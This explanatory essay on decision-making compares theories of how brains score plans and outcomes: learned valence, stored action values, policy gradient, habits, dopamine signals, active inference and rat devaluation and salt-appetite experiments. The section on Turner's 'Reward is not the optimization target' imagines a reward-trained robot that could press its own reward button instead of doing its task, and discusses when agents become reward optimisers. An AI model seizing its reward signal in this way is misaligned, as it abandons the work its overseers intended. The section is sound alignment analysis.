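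Thoughts about oneself widen the range of possible descriptions. *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, from another of Byrnes's series, distinguishes thinking about a tricky math problem from thinking about oneself in connection with it. How people picture themselves affects which concepts they associate with each other, and those associations can change what motivates them. Pride and the wish for approval probably influence many plans through such thoughts.

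Changes in description can also produce *circular preferences*, in which someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Byrnes imagines a prize-winner who must choose between sets of plates. Set A is five lovely plates, set B is the same five plus ten ugly ones, and set C is five plates that are just okay. Some people might choose B over A because it contains more plates, C over B because its plates are better on average, and A over C for the same reason.

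Fixed values for the three sets can't produce this pattern. If V(B) is greater than V(A), and V(C) is greater than V(B), then V(C) must be greater than V(A), but choosing A over C requires the opposite. The pattern is possible if the other set on offer changes what people notice about a set. Suppose a lovely plate is worth 10, an ordinary one 6 and an ugly one 1. The average plate is worth 10 in A, 4 in B and 6 in C. Someone who thinks about averages prefers A to C and C to B. But if seeing A beside B makes them think about the number of plates, they take B, which has 15 plates while A has 5.

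One reader asked why a person who chose C over B because of B's ugly plates wouldn't also choose A over B. Byrnes replied that seeing the same five lovely plates in A and B prompts the idea that the winner could keep those five and do something else with the other ten. Fewer people would think of this when comparing B with C. This makes the cycle possible but not necessarily likely, and Byrnes doesn't know of anyone who has run the experiment. He bases his guess on similar choices that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman discusses.

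He expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences too, though fewer as they learn. An agent that notices a conflict between two of its preferences can usually satisfy both better by reconciling them, so it tends to get in the habit of finding and removing such conflicts. The cycles that remain may be harder to notice.

### What would tell the two views apart

Byrnes agrees with Herd that a plan can bring its likely consequences to mind, and that a learned critic then responds to them. They differ over what else the critic responds to. In a simple version of Byrnes's view, the valence of a plan is a sum:

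valence = value of the action + value of the predicted outcome

The values of the action and the outcome both depend on how the person describes them to themselves. Byrnes has suggested that the two values combine by something like addition in at least some circumstances, but he hasn't explained or defended it.

Suppose an applicant is certain that a lie will get them a job. The job is worth 8 to them and lying is worth −5, so the plan to lie has a valence of 3. If the applicant thinks of the lie as polish that every candidate adds, lying might be worth only −1 and the plan 7. If the critic scored only the outcome, the plan would be worth 8 under either description, unless the applicant also predicted guilt or discovery.

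Byrnes's view includes both simpler views as special cases. Without the value of the action, it reduces to Herd's formula when the outcome is certain, and without the value of the outcome, it reduces to a stored action value. This makes his view harder to refute, because choices that fit either simpler view also fit his.

The views make different predictions when an experimenter varies the action and the outcome separately. Suppose a rat has pressed a lever for sugar water for weeks, and pressing has gained a value of 2, by the same process as the phone, on top of the drink's 10. The rat has also watched a chain release the same drink but has never pulled it. The chain is worth 10 on either view, while the lever is worth 10 if the rat scores only outcomes and 12 if it scores whole thoughts. The experimenter then makes the sugar water worthless to the rat and lets it see that the chain now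 releases food pellets, worth 6. The chain is now worth 6 on either view, but the lever is worth 0 if only outcomes count and 2 if whole thoughts do.

| What the rat scores | Both give sugar water | Lever gives worthless sugar water, chain gives pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes | No preference | Chain |
| Stored action values | Lever | Lever |
| Whole thoughts | Lever | Chain |

Only the last row combines a preference for the familiar action with an immediate response to the change in the drink. Even that result could have other explanations. The rat might favour the lever at first because it is less sure the chain will work, and an agent that averaged stored action values with a planner's estimates could make the same two choices.

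Changing only the description, as with the plates, is a good test of any theory in which each outcome has one fixed value. It is a weaker test of Herd's theory, in which the critic also responds to concepts and so could value the same outcome differently under two descriptions.

A better test between Herd's and Byrnes's views would offer people two routes to the same result, one of which involves an action they dislike, such as deceiving someone. Participants would predict everything that would follow from each route, including how guilty they would feel, and the experimenters would compare only routes with matching predictions. If people still avoided the deception, scoring outcomes alone could not explain their choice. If they no longer avoided it, the action would matter only through its expected results, and Herd's simpler account would be enough.

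### Ordering cake for next week

In a 2023 essay, one critic doubts that ordering cake a week ahead involves much prediction. The critic thinks long-term planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people learn from each other, not a general ability to search a world model. Byrnes can vividly imagine eating the cake, but in the critic's view, "if I order food, it will arrive next week" is only a story he has picked up, along with the habit of ordering ahead and perhaps an image of himself as someone who deserves a treat. The critic also enjoys cake but had never thought of ordering food a week in advance.

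The critic also asks how the brain could have learned that an order leads to a cake when the reward comes a week after the call. This is a serious problem for an agent that stores action values, because something has to connect the reward to the earlier call. It is less serious in Byrnes's account, where the world model learns by predicting what will happen and needs no reward, as with the rats in the empty maze. People can also learn from others how bakeries work. The cake gained its valence at the first bite, and the plan gets valence from the cake as soon as Byrnes thinks of the two together, so no learning signal has to link the reward back to the call.

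The critic is more persuasive about where plans come from. A Thought Assessor can only score a thought that occurs to the person, and Byrnes says little about why some plans occur to people and others don't. If most plans come from imitation, people might score predicted outcomes well and still choose only among the few plans their culture supplies. In the critic's own example, someone who loves cake but never thinks of ordering it in advance may lack the idea rather than the motivation.

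The critic also claims that people don't viscerally model the wider world, meaning distant results don't move them the way food on a fork does. Byrnes now partly agrees, saying that most bodily predictions, with the exception of valence, start only seconds before the event. A distant cake won't make his mouth water, but the thought of it can still feel good enough to make him pick up the phone.

That leaves open how much of a long-term plan's appeal comes from its outcome. The critic's example is a student near the end of high school who looks at colleges because it is the normal thing to do, or because the kind of person they want to be would do it. Byrnes's model allows for this, since being that kind of person is part of the thought and can have its own valence, as it did for the nauseous man on the phone to the bakery. If such cases are typical, people score whole thoughts, but the distant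 outcome contributes little to the total. One test would be whether students still apply after learning that a degree won't lead to the career they had in mind. Those who were planning for the career should lose interest, while those drawn by the idea of being a college applicant should carry on.

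## Views on which choice needs no learned value of outcomes

Herd and Byrnes both accept that people sometimes act without thinking about an outcome. Other researchers think people usually choose this way, or argue that people can even deliberate without a learned number for how good each outcome is.

### Policies shaped by reward

The rat that stored action values pressed the left lever because 10 is more than 6. A simpler learner stores no estimate of the reward from either lever, only an inclination towards each one, which reward makes stronger or weaker. Programmers call this method *policy gradient*. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) review findings about behaviour and the brain in *Value-free reinforcement learning*. They think policy gradient explains these findings more simply than a comparison of learned values does.

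If θ is the strength of an inclination, the chance of pressing left is:

π(left) = exp(θ_left) / [exp(θ_left) + exp(θ_right)]

After each action, the agent changes θ by:

α(R − b) ∇log π(a | s)

R is the total reward that followed the action, and b is a baseline, typically the reward the agent has come to expect. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more likely. The agent moves θ in that direction if R is above b and in the opposite direction if R is below b. Adding the same constant to every reward gives the agent an equivalent problem, as Grosse notes in *CSC321 Lecture 21*, so subtracting a baseline doesn't change which policy is best.

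With two levers, each press changes θ for the chosen lever by α(R − b)(1 − π(a)) and θ for the other by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose both θ values start at 0, α is 0.1 and the baseline b is 8. Pressing left brings sugar water worth 10, so θ_left rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and θ_right falls to −0.1. The chance of pressing left is now 55%. If the rat had instead pressed right and received pellets worth 6, 2 below the baseline, the chance of pressing left would also have risen to 55%.

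If the sugar water then loses its value in another cage, this rat keeps pressing left, as the agent with stored action values does, but it has stored less information. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give the example of four actions that earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns action values learns roughly those numbers. An actor trained by a critic may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes the third action and has no record that the fourth is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

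This loss of information can lead an agent to choose the worse option. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. The experimenters then had them choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. People tended to choose the punishing option, although its value was clearly lower. A policy learner would do the same, because it had learned to choose that option over its original alternative and to avoid the rewarding option in the other pair. But so would an agent that scored each option relative to the average of its original pair, so the result is evidence only against agents that value all options on one absolute scale.

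*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) makes a more direct comparison by fitting two models to the behaviour of nine mice that were learning to collect a reward delivered some time after a cue. The models had the same number of adjustable parameters, but the one that directly learned a policy fitted the behaviour better than the one that learned values.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object that such models still need value to learn. When a rat has to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray to get a pellet, the press itself brings no immediate reward. An agent that trained each action only on immediate reward would never learn to press. R therefore has to include the later pellet, which makes R a sample of the action value of pressing, though the agent discards it after one use. Fox and Loewenstein suspect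 that experiments in which each trial ends right after one choice have misled people, because reward and value are the same in those experiments.

Their objection weakens the claim that the method is simpler. In the method's basic form, the agent has to remember everything it did until the rewards have come in, whereas an agent that learns action values can update them at each step. The objection doesn't affect the account of choice, since they agree that the agent consults no value when it acts.

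### Habits built by repetition

A habit may not need reward at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, built a model in which taking an action strengthens it, whatever it leads to. The idea is an old one, and Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace it to William James and other early psychologists. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a version of the rule, in which H is the strength of a habit:

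H(a) ← H(a) + α(1 − H(a)) for the action taken

H(b) ← H(b) + α(0 − H(b)) for each other action

If both levers start at 0.5 and α is 0.1, one left press changes them to 0.55 for left and 0.45 for right. After twenty left presses, they are at 0.94 and 0.06. The rule ignores reward, so a press that delivers worthless sugar water strengthens the habit as much as any other press. The agent with stored action values switched levers after five bad drinks, but an agent with only this rule would never switch. Something else has to pick good actions at first and break the habit later. Neuroscience News reports in *Train the Brain to Form Good Habits Through Repetition* that when Miller and colleagues trained simulated rats heavily on one lever, the rats stuck to it even after it stopped giving rewards.

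Under this rule, Byrnes may have formed his habit of taking out his phone simply by doing it often. If Twitter became dull, Byrnes's account implies that prediction errors would gradually lower the value of reaching for the phone, but under the rule each reach would still strengthen the habit.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tried to separate the effects of repetition and reward on people's habits. They trained participants over several days on two new tasks, one of which gave no rewards, and varied how often people made each choice. The more often participants had made a choice in training, the stronger their habit was in the later test. However, the strength of this habit was only weakly related to the usual laboratory measures of habit, and unrelated to the habits that people reported in daily life. Repetition alone can evidently build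 some tendency to act, but this tendency may not be the one behind everyday habits.

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) is a larger analysis, covering seven datasets with 594 people. In most of them, participants learned which of three keys went with each picture, and saw after each press whether they were right. Each block had between two and six pictures. Because every picture had two wrong keys, Collins could check whether people avoided the mistake they had already made. They did when a block had two or three pictures. In four of the five datasets with six-picture blocks, people in those blocks avoided it no more often than chance. Late in learning, people in two datasets tended to repeat their earlier mistakes when a block had many pictures.

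No model that combined working memory with ordinary reward learning reproduced this pattern, including one whose reward learner did not learn from mistakes at all. The model that fitted best combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened whichever key the person had pressed, right or wrong. That process cannot find the right key by itself, but working memory usually steers people to the right key, so they press it more often and the slow process strengthens it. Someone who saw only the final choices could easily mistake the result for learned value.

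Collins doesn't rule out reward learning. A model with all three processes fitted worse but could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and reward learning may play a larger role in other tasks. Working memory in this model also responds to whether an answer was right, so outcomes still guide people's choices while they are learning.

### A dopamine signal for actions

If repetition builds habits, the brain needs a signal that strengthens the actions an animal takes. Theorists had proposed an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. In the habit rule, this error is the term 1 − H(a), which shrinks from 0.5 to 0.06 over the twenty presses. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found dopamine signals in mice that behave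 this way.

Greenstreet and colleagues measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum while mice used sounds to choose where to go for water. A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, which set off a burst of tones. It then went to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. In the ventral striatum of seven mice, dopamine tracked reward and behaved like the usual reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, recordings from ten mice showed that dopamine rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, with no clear response to the tones or the water.

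Movement alone does not explain this signal, because it shrank as the mice learned which way to turn for each sound. It grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the mice were making the same turn. Giving the mice more or less water than they expected changed dopamine in the ventral striatum but not in the tail of the striatum.

To test whether the signal drives learning, the experimenters used light to release dopamine in the tail as a mouse made its choice. The light had no effect on the choice the mouse was making at the time, but over a session the mouse became more likely to turn that way. Releasing dopamine when the mouse reached the port, and so learned the outcome, did not produce this bias. Mice also did not come to prefer a place where they had received the stimulation, so it probably wasn't rewarding in itself. The signal also matters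 for normal learning. Nine mice that had lost the dopamine neurons supplying the tail learned more slowly than five control mice and never did as well.

Greenstreet and colleagues then simulated the task. A learner with only action prediction errors failed to learn it, because it began by choosing at random and kept repeating those choices. Combined with an actor and critic trained by reward, it learned faster than the actor and critic did alone. If the actor's learning faded once rewards had become predictable, the habit came to control the choices. Results in mice were consistent with this, as switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no effect early in training and had a consistent effect only after a mouse was choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

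This is good evidence that an animal can come to choose without relying on stored values. Which habit forms still depends on reward, since the mice first had to find out which turns brought water. Each sound also had one right answer that stayed the same for weeks, and habits should work best under those conditions. The same part of the striatum also responds to threats such as loud noises. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that different dopamine neurons may carry the two signals, but they leave the question open.

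### Choosing without a common currency

Hayden and Niv think that even deliberate choices may not involve value, meaning a single number on a scale that covers food, water, money and free time. They accept that the brain can probably work out such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it normally does.

An agent can often choose without assigning a value to each outcome. Someone offered an orange or a car only has to notice whether they are thirsty or need to get somewhere. For closer decisions, a rule of thumb may be enough. A person looking for a flat can compare rents, take the cheapest if the difference is large, and otherwise compare sizes. Rules like this reproduce several well-known oddities in how people choose between gambles, including some circular preferences. People in experiments also tend to look up one feature for all the options before moving on to the next, which would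 be an odd way to work out a total value for each option.

Value is also hard to measure. People give different answers when asked in different ways what something is worth to them, which led the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic to conclude that people construct their preferences when asked. Neuroscientists usually infer value from choices, so anything that affects choices, such as attention or a tendency to press the same button again, will look like value in the brain. Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test, which to their knowledge nobody had tried. If neurons encode value on a common scale, they should respond to a new combination of two offers of 0.05 ml of juice as they do to a single offer of 0.10 ml.

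Some evidence for value signals in the brain is hard to dismiss as a side effect. Once an animal has drunk its fill of a juice, its orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, responds less to an odour that signals that juice, as *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) recounts. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, although sceptical of a common currency, describes brain activity that tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at attractive faces. Electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex also changes choices, which *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* treats as proof that the signals help to cause them. But damaging or silencing the region has had conflicting effects, as *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes, which makes the causal case less clear.

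The stimulation results show that the signals influence choice rather than merely accompany it, but they don't show that the signals lie on a common scale. Neurons that encoded only which option the animal currently prefers would also respond less after it had drunk its fill, and stimulating them could also change its choice.

As an alternative, Hayden and Niv favour an actor trained by a critic, but the critic still has to combine juice, effort and pain into one prediction error. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning assumes a common scale for rewards in this sense, though the scale need not be consistent from one situation to another. Their argument therefore applies more to choosing than to learning.

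In Herd's formula, Hayden and Niv's doubts concern V(o), the score for each outcome, not P(o | s, a), the prediction that the outcome will follow. A rat that expects sugar water from the left lever but is sick of it can switch to the right lever without assigning either food a numerical value. If Hayden and Niv are right, an animal that adapts at once to a change in its food has shown that it predicts outcomes, but not that a critic scores them.

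### Reward as a shaper of thoughts

Alignment researchers care about a different possible mistake, assuming that an agent trained by reward will want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that it generally won't. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A person like this would choose the reward from eating pizza over the pizza itself.

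Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin at the time, so the reward strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because no reward has ever strengthened a computation aimed at the button. It may have a reason not to, since pressing the button would turn it into an agent that cares about buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

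Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in a maze, training also selects for reaching red objects. He also compares training to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people who care mainly about doing so.

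Turner and Quintin Pope later developed *shard theory*, which holds that a person's values consist of many separate computations, or shards. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. For example, one shard might respond to pizza when the person is hungry, and another to a friend in trouble.

Byrnes agrees with much of this. In his model too, a person comes to want cake because they were thinking about cake, not reward, when the reward arrived. Turner quotes him as saying that experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if such agents planned to maximise future reward. Turner thinks many of those experts actually believe this.

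Byrnes's model and Turner's argument differ on what happens after learning. In Byrnes's model, innate circuits can still make a plan less appealing on the spot, as nausea did in the example of phoning the bakery. Turner's argument doesn't require such circuits or a separate evaluator, because reward has already changed the computations that produce the action. In a purely trained policy, nausea affects the choice only if earlier learning happened to make those computations sensitive to it.

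Turner's agents can still care about outcomes. He expects a capable robot to steer towards a future in which someone has put the rubbish away, so a shard can contain a prediction and a plan. But the agent doesn't need a learned estimate of how much reward that future would bring.

Turner's conclusion is less secure for brain-like agents than for the ones he mainly had in mind. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, though he had written that he thought its main lessons applied more widely. An agent that predicts its own reward and searches for the plan with the most reward would be a reward optimiser by construction, and Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined that way. Herd's planner falls between model-free agents and reward optimisers, because it searches for outcomes that its critic rates highly, and the critic learned its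 ratings from reward. Turner also admits that most people who weren't very hungry would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He takes this as a sign that people do care about their own experience, though usually not above everything else.

### Preferences as expected observations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of *active inference* bases choice on predicted outcomes but not on reward. An agent has a probability distribution over the observations it expects to make if things go well, and it acts to bring those observations about. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston and colleagues specified such a distribution for a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, and the car got up the hill without a reward signal.

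In later versions of the theory, the agent chooses the action or plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, which is the sum of two terms, risk and ambiguity:

G(a) = Σ P(o | a) ln[P(o | a) / C(o)] + Σ P(s | a) × entropy(o | s)

C(o) is the preferred probability of observation o. The first term, risk, measures how much the predicted observations differ from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the agent would be about what it will observe even if it knew the true state of the world.

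Suppose a rat's preferred probabilities are 0.8 for sugar water and 0.2 for pellets. The left lever always delivers sugar water and the right lever always delivers pellets, so there is no ambiguity. Pressing left has an expected free energy of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and pressing right has −ln 0.2 = 1.61, so the rat presses left, which has the lower expected free energy. If the rat gets sick of sugar water and the probabilities change to 0.05 and 0.95, the expected free energies become 3.00 and 0.05, and it immediately switches to the right lever. So far, this is the model-based agent in different notation, with ln C(o) as the value of an outcome.

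The two come apart when a choice can teach the agent something. With some algebra, the formula becomes:

−G(a) = Σ P(o | a) ln C(o) + expected information gain

The first part is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. The second is how much the agent expects to learn about the state of the world.

Suppose the rat still likes sugar water, and the experimenter adds a third lever that draws on one of two hidden tanks, with a 0.8 chance of sugar water and a 0.2 chance of pellets. The predicted observations match the preferred ones exactly, so the risk is 0. The ambiguity is also 0, because each tank gives only one food and one taste therefore reveals which tank it is. The third lever has a lower total than the left one, 0 compared with 0.22, so the rat gives up a certain drink for a gamble that may bring a food it likes less. An agent that only added up values would not make this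 trade, because it would value the gamble at −0.50 and the certain drink at −0.22.

Active inference gives information a fixed worth relative to food, so it is more than a change of notation. But programmers can also give a reinforcement learner a bonus for finding things out, so an animal that explored in this way wouldn't prove that its brain works by active inference. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) ask whether explaining adaptive behaviour requires reward, and try to connect the two approaches. They conclude that an optimal policy amounts to a set of prior expectations about how the world will unfold.

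How far the theory can do without learned value depends on where C(o), the agent's preferred probabilities for outcomes, comes from. In the car example, the researchers supplied it. A rat that gets sick of sugar water has to change its preferred probabilities somehow, and if it does so by tasting the drink, it has learned how good an outcome is. The agent still doesn't need a critic's estimate of all the reward that will follow an outcome, but without one it has to predict those later events each time it plans.

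## Does behaviour follow the current worth of an outcome?

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran a test on real rats much like the imagined one with sugar water. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received a second food for free. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and others an aversion to the free food. To create the aversion, they let a rat eat the food and then injected it with lithium chloride, which made it ill.

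The rats then returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything (an *extinction test*). Without food, the rats couldn't learn from tasting it again and had to rely on what they already knew. Those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. All the rats had been ill, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

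This procedure, *outcome devaluation*, became the standard test of whether an animal is working for an outcome. Adams and Dickinson's rats must have stored something about which food the lever produced, not only a value for pressing it.

Long practice can weaken the effect, as in the results that Daw and colleagues set out to explain. In 1982 Adams found that rats pressed less for the devalued food after 100 rewarded presses, but not after 500. Rats also tend to stay more sensitive to devaluation if faster pressing brings more food than if food becomes available only after a certain time. In a later experiment, rats that had practised a sequence of actions for 60 days adjusted their overall performance as much as rats with 20 days of practice, although long practice changed how devaluation affected their speed.

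### Salt and thirst

An outcome's worth can also change because the animal's body has changed. If the animal has never tried the outcome in its new bodily state, it has had no chance to learn the new worth.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, created such a case with salt. They squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into rats' mouths. Before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound and stayed out for eight seconds. Pressing it had no effect. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some stayed against the opposite wall.

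The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that imitate the effects of sodium deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it, and they sniffed it, nibbled it and pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They remained as keen on the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that signalled nothing, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active. When salt water followed the salt lever later that day, the rats showed signs of liking the water, but the lever didn't become any more attractive. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, they lost much of their interest in the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water in the meantime.

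*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes earlier experiments by Dickinson and Dawson in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and gave them an extinction test, in which neither action was rewarded. The rats favoured the action that had earned sugar water only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. This suggests that rats without that experience could not work out what a drink was now worth.

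Dickinson and his colleagues call this *incentive learning*, meaning that an animal learns how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state. Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when rats became less thirsty. Over six days, 32 rats alternated between being thirsty and having unlimited water. Half tried a flavoured drink on the thirsty days, and half on the days with unlimited water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Before the extinction test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked.

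| Condition when first trying the drink | Condition in the test | Presses, compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Rats that had only ever had the drink when thirsty kept pressing the lever at their training rate, even though they had just drunk plenty of water. Once the lever delivered the drink again, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to their training rates, than the two thirsty groups. The drink was therefore worth less to rats that weren't thirsty, but those that had never had it in that state hadn't taken this into account beforehand.

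In a further experiment, 36 rats earned one drink with a lever and another with a chain. They had tried one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When tested without thirst, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had tried while not thirsty. They had tried both drinks in the same box, so the box can't explain the difference.

These results fit an agent that predicts outcomes but scores them with stored values. In Herd's formula, the rat has a good estimate of P(o | s, a), the chance that pressing leads to the drink, but an out-of-date V(o), the drink's worth. New experience with the drink corrects V(o), which then affects pressing without further practice at the lever.

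Illness can work in the same way. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which thirsty rats pressed for sugar water in a single session and became ill immediately afterwards. They pressed less in the next test only if they had tasted sugar water again after the illness. Balleine and Dickinson's explanation is that the illness changes how the rat will react to the drink, but the rat learns this only by tasting it. Adams and Dickinson's rats could taste the food again after becoming ill because the experimenters paired it with illness several times.

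However, rats don't always need new experience. When Shipley and Colwill used more dilute sugar water, thirsty rats favoured it without having tried it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that the weak solution tasted like ordinary water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. Rats trained while thirsty and tested while hungry also immediately favoured the action that had earned sugar water over one that had earned salt water. Experimenters can therefore easily underestimate how much an animal has learned about an outcome.

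### The lever and the food flap

The same rat can adjust one action to its hunger but not another. In Balleine's 1992 experiment, hungry rats pressed a lever for food and then pushed open a flap to reach it. When tested after eating freely, rats that had never had this food on a full stomach still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained on a full stomach and tested hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap.

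The flap might have smelled of food, which could have given the rats a cue that the lever lacked. Balleine and his colleagues therefore removed the flap and trained rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, for a food pellet. Once the rats had eaten their fill, they cut back on the action just before the pellet, but they cut back on the earlier action only if they had previously eaten the pellets while full.

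Balleine and colleagues repeated the test in 2005, using illness to devalue the outcome. Sixteen thirsty rats performed two actions in a fixed order to get sugar water. Half received an injection that made them ill straight after the session, and half received the same injection six hours later, too late to devalue the drink. In the extinction test, the rats that became ill straight away performed the second action, just before the drink, less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after training, and half of them then tasted sugar water again. Tasting it again reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. The lever came first for half of the rats and the chain for the other half, so the differences between the two actions were due to their order rather than the kind of movement.

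This pattern also helps explain a conflicting result. Rescorla found that after a food had made hungry rats ill once, they cut back on the action that earned it, even though they hadn't tasted the food again. His rats didn't have to push a panel to reach the food, so the lever was closer to the reward. When Balleine and his colleagues removed the panel from their apparatus, lever pressing also responded immediately to changes in hunger.

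Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, propose that hunger and thirst affect actions through two processes. In the *Pavlovian* process, the animal learns that a signal or place goes with an outcome, regardless of what the animal does, and bodily needs can act directly through this association. The other process uses the worth the animal has learned to give the outcome through incentive learning. Actions close to the food seem to depend more on the Pavlovian process, and earlier actions more on the learned worth.

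### Changing the pull of a signal

The salt lever is a problem for a simple critic. The signal had a bad value after training, and no prediction error had corrected it when the rats first approached it in their new state. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a solution. Incentive salience is their term for the "wanting" that a signal produces, and they calculate it afresh each time the animal meets the signal:

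W(s) = r̃ + γV(s′)

Here r̃ is the learned reward, r, adjusted for the animal's present condition, and V(s′) is the stored value of whatever comes next. The adjustment depends on κ (kappa), which is above 1 when the body needs the reward more than it did during training and below 1 when it needs it less. If κ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary stored value. The adjustment can take two forms:

r̃ = κr, or r̃ = r + ln κ

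Zhang and colleagues multiply the learned reward by κ when a reward becomes stronger or weaker, and add ln κ when something bad becomes good. Suppose the salt water has a learned reward of −1.3, and κ rises to 5. Multiplying gives −6.5, which would make the lever even more repulsive. Adding gives −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, so the lever becomes slightly attractive. A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of different salt solutions, making the most disgusting one the most attractive.

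Choosing whichever of two rules gives the required result is unsatisfying. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (2018) removes the need for an additive rule by giving salt water several features, each with its own multiplier. For example, the sodium might be worth 1 and the harsh taste −4, for a total of −3. If sodium deficiency multiplies the worth of the sodium by 6, the total becomes 6 − 4 = 2.

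The formula of Zhang and colleagues also implies that a bodily change affects a signal's value more if the signal comes just before the reward. Suppose one signal leads to another, which leads to a reward worth 10, with γ at 0.9. The later signal has a value of 10 and the earlier one a value of 9. If κ then rises to 2, the later signal's value rises to 20, but the earlier one's stays at 9 because it comes entirely from the stored V(s′). In rats trained with two signals in a row, amphetamine mainly strengthened the response of reward-related neurons to the later signal, as Zhang and colleagues expected. They wrote the formula for signals, but if the same arithmetic applied to actions, hunger would make a rat keener to open the flap but no keener to press the lever.

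The formula doesn't specify how the brain selects which signals to adjust. Zhang and colleagues give each appetite its own κ, so a lack of salt makes the salt lever, but not the sugar lever, more attractive. The brain must therefore have stored more about the salt lever than a single number for how bad it was.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) argues that Pavlovian learning has its own model-based form. On this account, the lever brings the salty taste to mind, and the brain evaluates that taste according to the body's current state, so it can assign a value the rat has never experienced. This is close to scoring a predicted outcome, but the rat isn't choosing an action to get the salt, because nothing it does to the lever affects whether the salt arrives.

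### Two ways to revalue a thought

Byrnes objects to calling this model-based. In his view, the rule that salt is good when the body lacks it is built into the rat's hypothalamus and brainstem, not learned. He thinks the term should cover only the cortex's learned world model, which predicts what will happen. The innate rule turns a need for salt and an expected salty taste into motivation, but makes no prediction itself.

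He explains the salt and thirst results with two pathways. In his model, the valence of a thought depends partly on a learned guess and partly on an innate estimate, and a change in the body can affect either one.

Thirsty rats prefer sugar water after drinking it while thirsty because the experience changes the valence they predict for it. The feeling of thirst is part of the rat's current thought, so the Thought Assessor that predicts valence can learn that thirst and sugar water together are good. Later, when the thirsty rat thinks of pressing the lever and getting sugar water, the Thought Assessor predicts high valence and the rat presses. A rat that has had sugar water only while hungry hasn't learned that the combination is good.

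A change in the innate estimate explains why the rat approaches the salt lever after the injections. The lever still leads the assessors to predict the same salty taste, but the innate circuits give this prediction a low estimate when the body has enough sodium and a high one when it has too little. Suppose the learned guess is still −6, the innate estimate has risen to 10, and the innate estimate gets three quarters of the weight. The valence is then 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 10 = 6, so the rat approaches.

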